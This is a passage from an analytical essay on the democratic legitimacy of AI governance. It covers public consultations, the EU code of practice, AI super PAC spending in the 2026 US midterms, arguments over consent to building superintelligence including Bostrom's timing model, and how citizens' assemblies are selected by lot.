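Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and let anyone submit written comments before making it final. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection, so one well-argued letter can matter more than a thousand identical ones. Most consultations on AI strategy lack this protection because they lead to reports rather than rules.

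*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations, in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Aaronson and Moreno chose countries that published the comments, sorted the respondents into groups, and looked for evidence that officials had used what people wrote. Australia received 510 submissions, about one for every 50,000 people. Colombia received 73, about one for every 700,000, and the United States received 326, about one for every million.

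The respondents were rarely a cross-section of the public. In Colombia, academics sent more than half the responses, and the breakdown lists only one private individual. The American consultation asked whether developers should publish the inner workings of powerful models for anyone to download. Individuals sent 74 percent of the comments, but Aaronson and Moreno think most were insiders with a stake in the question. The agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and many people answered only a few.

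The governments also differed in how they treated the comments:

| | Time to comment | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | An interim response in January 2024 matched concerns to planned measures and named some of the submissions behind them |
| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | The final roadmap came out six days after the deadline, with the same structure as the draft |
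| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | The final report did not show how comments had influenced it |

Six days before the comment period closed, the American official in charge said in a speech that his agency had "listened to concerns". Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used them to refine the document, but the final text did not mark any changes.

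Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which also held roundtables and a town hall that drew about 550 participants in total. It then set up a temporary expert group after people asked for specialised oversight. Low turnout doesn't mean a consultation failed either, because officials ask for comments to find problems they have missed, and a few hundred good comments can be enough for that. The stronger criticism is that two of the governments gave people no way to tell whether their comments had made any difference.

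### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which the elected European Parliament and the member governments passed in 2024, imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice. Signing the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they are obeying the law.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened the drafting of the code in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including developers, academics, civil society groups and organisations of authors and artists. Independent experts chaired the working groups, wrote successive drafts and took comments on each. The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Unlike the people who answered the three national consultations, these participants could see how the text changed and object again.

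Many of them thought industry had more influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model companies got their own workshops with the chairs while other participants had more limited ways to contribute. A coalition of organisations representing authors, performers and publishers said after publication that the drafters had largely ignored its members' feedback, although the copyright provisions existed to protect them.

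The third draft moved several risks, including large-scale discrimination, from the list that companies had to assess to a list that they could consider. Some members of parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the change was undemocratic because the drafters were narrowing a text that legislators had agreed on. An elected body can therefore lose control of its own law when it hands over the details, which is a drawback of the quick delegation supported by the aircraft example.

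The companies did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. Outsiders cannot tell how much each side's arguments influenced the drafters, since a change that a company requested may also have been a good idea. But a small charity that took part clearly did not get the same access as a company whose cooperation the code needed.

### Whose preferences become policy

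If governments mostly do what rich people and organised interests want, an electoral mandate is worth less than it appears. The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in American policy, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each question, they estimated the opinions of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

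Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion seemed to predict US policy when considered alone. When they also accounted for affluent opinion and interest groups, those two still mattered, but the influence of middle-income opinion fell almost to zero. The government adopted about 45 percent of the policy changes that four in five affluent people favoured, and about 18 percent of those that only one in five affluent people favoured.

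Later researchers disputed what this means. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income Americans got theirs 47 percent of the time.

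Gilens replied that the middle class has no power of its own if it gets what it wants only when richer people happen to want it too. That is a good point, but the 53–47 split suggests that the rich don't win nearly as often as the headline result implies. The poor may do worse than either group. None of this evidence covers AI, and the data end in 2002, before the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* let companies spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates.

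### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies' executives and investors used that freedom in the congressional elections of November 2026 by giving to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First, which wants stricter rules, received money from Anthropic and Amodei himself. It spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

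Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state law regulating AI and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. The race shows that a legislator can face millions of dollars in opposition spending for regulating AI, but not that money bought the seat, since more was spent for Bores than against him.

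After the primaries the groups became more cautious, changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) in the Intercept, a news site. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of federal election records, reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were running in safe seats. Spending on a candidate who is certain to win doesn't change the result, though it may help the donor get a hearing afterwards.

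Voters could not always tell what the money was for. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad recommended a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement, and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan was about AI. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

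Despite companies' spending, voters still chose candidates who favoured regulation, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. But NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI", and people who wanted much less AI had no comparable fund in these races.

### What a vote cannot do

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but what they authorised Congress to do about it is much less clear. A voter who wants strict rules for AI and low taxes may find that no candidate offers both, and whichever one she picks will claim her support on both issues. HR NEWS reported before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes, while a poll cited by Mother Jones afterwards found that more than half considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. Both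 may be right, since people can care about one issue and vote on another. Local ballots on data centres avoid this problem because voters decide a single question, but the United States has no national referendum.

Elections also exclude foreign citizens, so a data worker in Nairobi cannot vote in the country that regulates the model she helps to train. Her government has a seat in United Nations discussions, but American companies do not have to follow the conclusions.

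Amodei's combination of elected governments would include more of the people affected, depending on which democracies joined. It would still leave out most people under autocracies. In 2024 the world had 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, according to figures the Carnegie Endowment cites. People in those 91 countries did not freely choose their governments, so even a seat for every state would not give them a representative they had elected.

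## The case for asking consent before superintelligence is built

On Amodei's timetable, governments would begin to share control of AI after companies had already decided whether to build superintelligence. Some critics want the public to decide that question first.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national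 security adviser Susan Rice, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and later listed 134,015, about one for every 60,000 people alive.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the proposal, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about scientists better than the one about the public. Even if researchers proved that superintelligence would never kill anyone, people could still refuse it because it would take their jobs or leave them little to decide.

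The drafters did not define "buy-in" or specify whether a poll would be enough or a referendum would be needed, how large the majority must be, whether approval could lapse, or whose votes would count. In the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, the institute complained that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent", which is a stronger idea. A company can win buy-in through advertising after it has made its decision, but consent has to come beforehand, from people who are able to refuse.

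The vagueness probably made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same sentence, but it would be a serious defect in a law, because no government could tell when to lift the prohibition. A later coalition repeated both conditions in a March 2026 declaration, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reports that the bill would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Under such a law, an elected legislature would decide on the public's behalf, with the strengths and weaknesses of elected government generally.

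### The argument from imposed risk

The journalist Garrison Lovely describes Amodei's decision to build the technology as a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives". In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, attributes a similar view to Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In Rost's words, they hold that building superintelligence without humanity-wide consent is an "impermissible imposition".

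The moral argument behind these complaints runs as follows:

1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone alive to a risk of death, and nobody could opt out.
2. Anyone who exposes other people to a grave risk owes them a justification that they could accept, and should normally ask them first.
3. The companies trying to build superintelligence have not asked.
4. So they may not build it until people have agreed.

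Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Others, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, also quoted by Common Dreams, think the danger is imaginary. She wrote: "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." The case for asking consent does not depend on Hinton's estimate. Even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

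The argument for consent matters least to people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, believe superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, because building it would then be a terrible idea even if everybody had agreed. Consent matters most when the risk is between 1 and 20 percent and the benefits might be enormous, because sensible people could then disagree about whether to take the gamble.

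The claim that people who impose risks must ask first is harder to defend, because everyone imposes risks on strangers all the time. A driver slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that people have a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that this right can be overridden when the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

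Driving roughly passes this test. Pedestrians also rely on ambulances and delivery vans, legislatures set the speed limits, and an injured person can sue. A developer of superintelligence would fail it today, because no legislature has decided how much risk of extinction is acceptable and nobody could claim compensation afterwards. Hansson's test therefore requires a fair arrangement for the people in danger, which is weaker than a duty to ask each person. It is hard to see how a company could set one up for everyone by itself.

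A defender of the companies can also argue that the public has had a say, since voters elect legislatures that could have banned superintelligence and haven't. Whether the lack of a ban counts as consent depends on what consent means.

### Four things called consent

A patient gives individual consent before an operation. She learns what the surgeon proposes, she can refuse, and her agreement covers only her.

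Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from a person's conduct. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who merely travels on a country's highways has tacitly agreed to obey its laws. David Hume answered that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Tacit consent requires a realistic option to leave. Someone who keeps paying for ChatGPT has arguably accepted its terms of service, but no one could leave a world that contains superintelligence.

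Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were well informed and reasonable. It helps check whether an arrangement is fair, since terms that nobody would accept are probably bad. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. If a man would have sold his painting for $100 yesterday, a buyer still can't take it for $100 today without his agreement.

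In collective authorisation, a group decides by a procedure such as a vote, and the result binds even those who voted against it. People on the losing side have had an equal part in the decision, which is often the most that politics can offer, but they have not consented in the way a patient consents to treatment.

Much of the language about superintelligence is persuasive because it evokes individual consent. Gambling with someone's life without asking sounds like operating on her without asking. But the signatories demand "strong public buy-in", which can only be collective.

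### A veto for everyone

If building superintelligence required the individual consent of all eight billion people, it would never happen. Infants can't consent, and even if only one adult in a billion objected, several people would have a veto. Some defenders of consent may welcome that result, but the rule would also forbid nearly everything else, including building dams, approving vaccine programmes and changing air traffic rules, since each puts at risk somebody who would object.

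The rule would also forbid halting the technology. Suppose a woman with a fatal illness believes, perhaps rightly, that superintelligence is her only chance of a cure. A worldwide prohibition would take away that chance without her consent. If she can veto the prohibition and her healthy neighbour can veto building superintelligence, the rule permits neither, although one of them has to happen.

Her neighbour can reply that building might kill him, while a prohibition would only let her disease take its course. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is a good reason to wait while people decide. But a prohibition does more than leave things alone, because governments would have to inspect data centres and punish those who broke the rules, and the people they stopped could demand a justification.

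A weaker principle survives, which is that no company or single government may expose everyone to a grave and irreversible risk on its own authority. It first needs authorisation from a procedure that gives the people at risk an equal say, and the decision should rest on reasons that somebody could honestly give to the losing side.

This principle doesn't specify how large the majority must be. Because extinction can't be reversed, there is a case for requiring more than a simple majority, as many countries do before they change their constitutions. But with a two-thirds threshold, 34 percent of voters could keep the prohibition in place even if everyone else, including people who are dying, wanted it lifted.

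Authorising superintelligence would also differ from electing a government because voters might be unable to reverse their decision. Some theories allow an agent to act for people who never chose it, as a trustee does, provided it serves their interests and they can revoke its authority. Rost argues that if people placed an AI system in a governing role, a vast gap in ability between it and them would undermine their capacity to judge its performance and revoke its authority. If so, people voting on whether to build superintelligence would also need to decide whether to accept a possible loss of control, and the result would bind children who had no part in the vote.

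### Bostrom's case for going ahead

The most developed argument against a long wait appeals to the interests of the people whose consent is at issue. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so refusing to build it also means letting people die. Bostrom is also one of the three philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, which explains how a mistaken launch can happen.

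His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

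which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

A second model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Meanwhile about 2.5 percent of people die annually of other causes. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time t is

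t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today (0.5), r is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105), m₀ is the present death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The answer is 9.4 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 19 percent. Another year would lower it by roughly two percentage points more, but about as many people would have died before they could benefit. Under the model's assumptions, a person alive today can expect 40 more years if nobody ever launches, 700 if somebody launches now, and about 910 if the launch comes after 9.4 years.

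By this calculation, the best policy therefore accepts nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Bostrom acknowledges this and tests other assumptions. In the same case, if people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, the best delay before launch grows to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay shrinks to 6.7 years.

The 97 percent figure is more fragile. With the same 3 percent discount, his formulas put the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch at about 44 percent. Most of the benefit in the simple model comes from centuries of life beyond any lifespan people have experienced, so the result depends heavily on how much people want those extra years.

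Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. Anyone who speaks for non-elite groups should take this seriously, because a healthy 30-year-old campaigner who wants to wait 20 years is asking more of an 80-year-old than of himself. However, the argument assumes that cures developed with superintelligence would reach the poor, and Bostrom's paper sets aside who would share in the benefits.

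*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment for months or a few years, during which researchers can study the actual system. The online version adds that any overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

### Why a calculation is not an agreement

Some objections concern what the model counts. Bostrom considers only people alive now, so the model leaves the loss of every future generation out of the harm of extinction. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The reply was that people do want these things, that the paper covers concern for children, and that many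 people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch.

Another difficulty is that, as Bostrom remarks in a footnote, the probability of disaster can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. By the simple model, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would then be worthwhile, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would call that mass murder. A defender can answer that if nobody knows in advance who will survive, each person faces the same odds as in the original gamble. That is correct, and consent matters here because nobody may enter other people in a lottery with such terrible odds unless those people agree.

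Bostrom's own comparison to surgery also supports asking consent, because a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. His calculation gives the patient a reason to agree, but at best it shows what she would agree to if she shared its assumptions, which is only hypothetical consent. She may not share them. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this caution in a further model, where the best wait in the 50 percent case is 8.4 years, but he takes the degree of caution from the research literature and applies it to everyone.

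The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" under present circumstances. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström mentions that he is 58. He probably has fewer years left than the average person in Bostrom's model, so by its logic he should be more eager for a launch than most. Either he has misjudged his interests or he cares about something the model leaves out. Bostrom acknowledges in general terms that people may misunderstand their interests and may also care about others. When a patient misunderstands an operation, the remedy is to explain it again and then let her decide.

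None of this refutes Bostrom's model, because he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But it is a reason not to treat his numbers as permission to build superintelligence. Refusing consent would also harm some people. A single launch would affect eight billion people, some much sicker than others, and a vote would let the healthy majority make the sick wait for any cures superintelligence might bring. Bostrom worries that if the people with influence are never very old or very ill, they may put off the launch again and again.

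He also worries that a prohibition is more likely to become permanent if it arises from a political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. That is a fair criticism of the Statement, since "strong public buy-in" gives no test for when the prohibition should end. People who want to build superintelligence eventually have as much reason as anyone to ask for a definition.

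### What the polls show

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults with its Statement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 5 percent favoured the status quo, while 64 percent gave one of two answers: that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Neither answer mentions public approval, so the poll supports the Statement's condition about safety more clearly than its condition about public buy-in.

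The News International reported that the poll cited with the March 2026 declaration found Americans preferred human control to speed of development by eight to one, but it did not give the wording or the number of people asked. The ratio is hard to interpret without the wording, because "control" sounds good to almost everyone, and a short question may not mention the cures and other benefits on which the case for speed depends. The exit poll in which two-thirds of American voters expected AI to do more harm than good did not include a question about superintelligence.

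With 2,000 respondents, chance would move a figure of 64 percent by only about two points either way. The bigger problem is that most respondents had probably never studied the question. Few people have a settled view on how much risk of extinction they would accept for a cure for cancer, and different wording could produce different answers, as it did when Kahneman and Tversky described the same disease programmes in two ways. A pollster who asked about "an AI that could cure your parents" might find much more support. The respondents were also all Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity.

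Such a poll is still good evidence that the developers don't already have the public's agreement, whatever they infer from sales. A patient can refuse heart surgery without understanding it, and her surgeon can't treat her ignorance as a yes. An uninformed "no" is therefore enough to show that individual consent is missing, though an uninformed "yes" would not show that anyone had consented.

A collective decision is different because a "no" also affects other people, such as those hoping for a cure. Either answer therefore needs to come from people who have heard the arguments. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". Polls can't provide that deliberation, because respondents answer alone in a few minutes and aren't accountable for the result.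 An assembly chosen by lot could hear the evidence, but it could authorise superintelligence only if the rest of the public had first given it that power.

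## The case for assemblies chosen by lot

Supporters of citizens' assemblies think the public has good reasons to give these bodies some authority over AI. Ancient Athens filled many public offices by lottery, and governments began returning to the idea in the 1980s. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes assemblies, cites a count of 733 of them between 1986 and October 2023, on subjects from city planning to abortion.

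### Why a lottery

Landemore and others argue for assemblies chosen by lot because a random sample is harder to lobby than officials, resembles the population, and has time to learn.

Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, says in Denizen's podcast *Citizens' Assemblies* that people drawn by lot need no campaign money and can't run for re-election. If lawmakers had been chosen this way, the AI super PACs of the 2026 midterms would have had no candidates to fund. Nobody can build influence with an assembly's members in advance either, because nobody knows who they will be.

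This protection weakens the longer members serve. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years, long enough for companies to identify them and hint at future jobs. Lobbyists who can't reach the members can still try to influence the organisers, who choose the question and the experts.

A lottery also brings in people who would never run for office or answer a government consultation. But a small assembly can miss small groups entirely. If 1 percent of a population does a certain kind of work, the chance that a random sample of 100 people includes none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For a sample of 40, it is about 67 percent.

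The last reason is that assembly members get more time than people answering a poll. They have several days, during which they meet experts and have to listen to people who disagree. Nenad Stojanović, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, says in EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* that an assembly turns "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". Separate evidence addresses whether those judgments are good. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* adds that not everybody can take part in every decision, so a lottery lets people take turns.

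Landemore goes further in her book *Politics Without Politicians*, arguing that electoral democracy is beyond repair and that citizens should rule without elected politicians. A hostile review, The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, says she would rescue the democratic idea "by wringing the democracy out of it". However, someone can accept all three reasons and still want to keep parliament, and most proposals for assemblies on AI would only add one to existing institutions.

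### The stag hunt

Landemore, Sorota and Tang made an early case for using lotteries to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs and is now its cyber ambassador. In September 2026, she and Landemore applied the idea to the AI race in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*.

They see a race between companies inside a race between countries. American developers and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win if America slowed down, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. So the race continues even if Amodei, Altman and Musk all want a slower pace.

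Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, a game they take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Many people would call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Any hunter can leave to chase a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only when he stops trusting the rest. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country can take by racing on alone.

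Players in a stag hunt will cooperate if they know that the others are keeping to the plan, which Landemore and Tang call assurance, while a prisoner's dilemma requires someone to punish cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 6 to a developer, a slowdown that any rival breaks is worth 0, and racing is worth 3. The developer should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that every rival will too. With four rivals, each independently 80 percent likely to keep to the plan, that chance is 0.8^4, or 41 percent, so the developer races and gets 3 instead of a possible 6. If better information raised its confidence in each rival to 90 percent, the chance would be 66 percent and it would slow down.

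The example depends on racing being worth only 3. Suppose winning the race is worth 10, and racing has a probability q of causing a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing. Racing is then worth 10 × (1 − q), which is less than 6 only if q is above 40 percent. A developer that puts the danger at 20 percent, the top of Geoffrey Hinton's range, would rather race even if it trusted its rivals completely. But if it values disaster at −100 instead of 0, racing becomes the worse choice once q passes about 4 percent. So whether the AI race is a stag hunt depends on how likely the players think disaster is and how bad they think it would be.

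Some leaders don't seem to believe much in cooperating to control AI. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as exaggerated. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek news report, says he told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. A leader who wanted to cooperate and feared only that others would cheat would be asking how to check on them. Amodei behaves more like one of the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt. He would slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows, because he fears that Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

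### A witness that all sides believe

Landemore and Tang say assurance requires both verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun on verification by promising outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk levels they check for, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the developers and national governments.

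Members chosen by lot might be trusted because someone like a nurse from Lagos has no shares in OpenAI and no career in the Chinese state. Assembling them is harder, and their independence from national governments looks like the weakest part of the plan. The lottery needs a list of people, and in many countries the government keeps the best one. DemocracyNext's guide cites an estimate that 72 percent of people lived in autocracies in 2022, so most members would go home to governments that could punish them for what they had said. If 100 members mirrored the world's population, about 17 would be Chinese and four American, which might worry the US government.

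An assembly also can't inspect a data centre, so it would have to rely on evaluators. If the Chinese government doesn't trust those evaluators, it has no obvious reason to trust 100 laypeople who rely on them. Members drawn by lot seem better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the companies now decide for themselves.

In an essay published a month earlier, Landemore proposed that the UN convene a global assembly to conclude a longer consultation. The UN's members are governments, so this is hard to reconcile with the independence that she and Tang asked for in September. States that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. She compared the text the assembly would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades. She conceded that many signatories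 break the Declaration every day. The decades it took to gain influence also count against using an assembly to slow the race, because the hunters need assurance now.

*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is pressing for citizen deliberation in the UN's talks on AI. Language may be less of an obstacle than it seems. DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens' Assemblies Work?* describes an observer at a European Union panel in late 2025 who often could not tell which language a speaker was using but followed the discussion easily through headphones.

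### From the question to the vote

Two assemblies on AI show how the procedure works. The Belgian government convened 60 people over three weekends between February and April 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. In November 2025, EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland for four days.

The organisers begin by setting the remit, the question the assembly has to answer. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* advises them to state it as a clear task. A British jury on editing human embryos had to say whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should take a particular step, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). The Belgian panel was asked a much looser question, how it thought AI should develop in Europe. A narrow remit usually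 produces an answer that officials can use, but it gives more power to whoever writes the question.

Organisers next send letters to people chosen by lottery, asking whether they are willing to take part. Switzerland's statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Belgian organisers sent 16,200 letters to names from a commercial database of three million residents, so most Belgians had no chance of being invited.

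Organisers then set quotas for how many seats should go to each age group, region, education level and so on, and hold a second lottery among the volunteers. Suppose they send 20,000 letters and 600 people volunteer for 100 seats. People without a degree are 60 percent of the population but only 30 percent of the volunteers, so a simple draw would give them about 30 seats. A quota reserves 60 seats for them, so each of the 180 volunteers without a degree has a 33 percent chance of being chosen, compared with about 10 percent for each of the other 420.

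Both groups received one seat for every 200 letters sent, so the selection looks unfair to graduates only if the letters are left out of the count. About 12,000 letters went to people without a degree, who received 60 seats, and about 8,000 went to graduates, who received 40.

When an assembly has several quotas at once, volunteers' chances of being selected can become very uneven for no good reason. Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). Suppose six people volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one man and one woman, and one person with a degree and one without. Four of the volunteers are women, three with degrees and one without, and two are men, one with a degree and one without. Only four pairs meet the quotas: the man without a degree and any of the three graduate women, or the graduate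 man and the woman without a degree.

Organisers who fill the seats one at a time might start with the men, since they are scarce, and toss a coin between them. Half the time they pick the graduate, whose only possible partner is the woman without a degree. Otherwise they pick the man without a degree and pair him with one of the three graduate women, so each of those women has about a 17 percent chance of a seat.

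The algorithm of Flanigan and colleagues works with whole panels instead. It calculates how often to draw each permitted panel so that the lowest chance of any volunteer is as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. Here it would draw each of the four pairs a quarter of the time. Five of the volunteers would have a 25 percent chance, and the man without a degree would have 75 percent because he belongs to three of the pairs. No other method gives the volunteer least likely to be chosen more than 25 percent. A real assembly has far too many possible panels to list, so the program searches for those that would most help the people with the lowest chances. Flanigan and colleagues reported that organisers had already used it to select more than 40 assemblies.

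The algorithm is fair to volunteers, but anyone who doesn't volunteer still has no chance. In the larger example only 1.5 percent of the invited people without a degree came forward. Quotas make sure that such people fill 60 seats, but they may be unusually confident, interested in technology or free at weekends. The Swiss figures show some of this self-selection:

| | Answered the survey (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Members (40) |
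|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| 8 to 10 on a scale from far left (0) to far right (10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in Vaud, the canton around Lausanne | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The second lottery corrected much of the bias in education and a little of the bias in politics, but it could not correct for traits without a quota. The members voted regularly, and most of their households had enough money or more. Very few members were unemployed, so the assembly heard little from people without jobs when it discussed job losses.

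The Belgian organisers tried harder to reach poorer people. They sent half their letters to people in less favourable circumstances, paid each member 320 euros, and provided childcare and hotel rooms. All 60 people turned up and only three dropped out. Even so, people who had not gone beyond lower secondary school held ten seats, while a proportional share would have been about 13, according to *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union.

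After the draw, members are briefed on the subject. In Lausanne they heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, and met two members of parliament. Belgian members began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and wrote down their own questions, which experts answered the next day. The Belgian organisers chose this order because an opening lecture would have defined the subject for them.

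Facilitators then run discussions in small groups and make sure everyone speaks. The Swiss members wrote their own rules on listening and speaking time, and did an exercise called the "power walk" to notice who was talking most. They grouped their concerns into eight clusters by the end of the second day and reduced these to five on the third.

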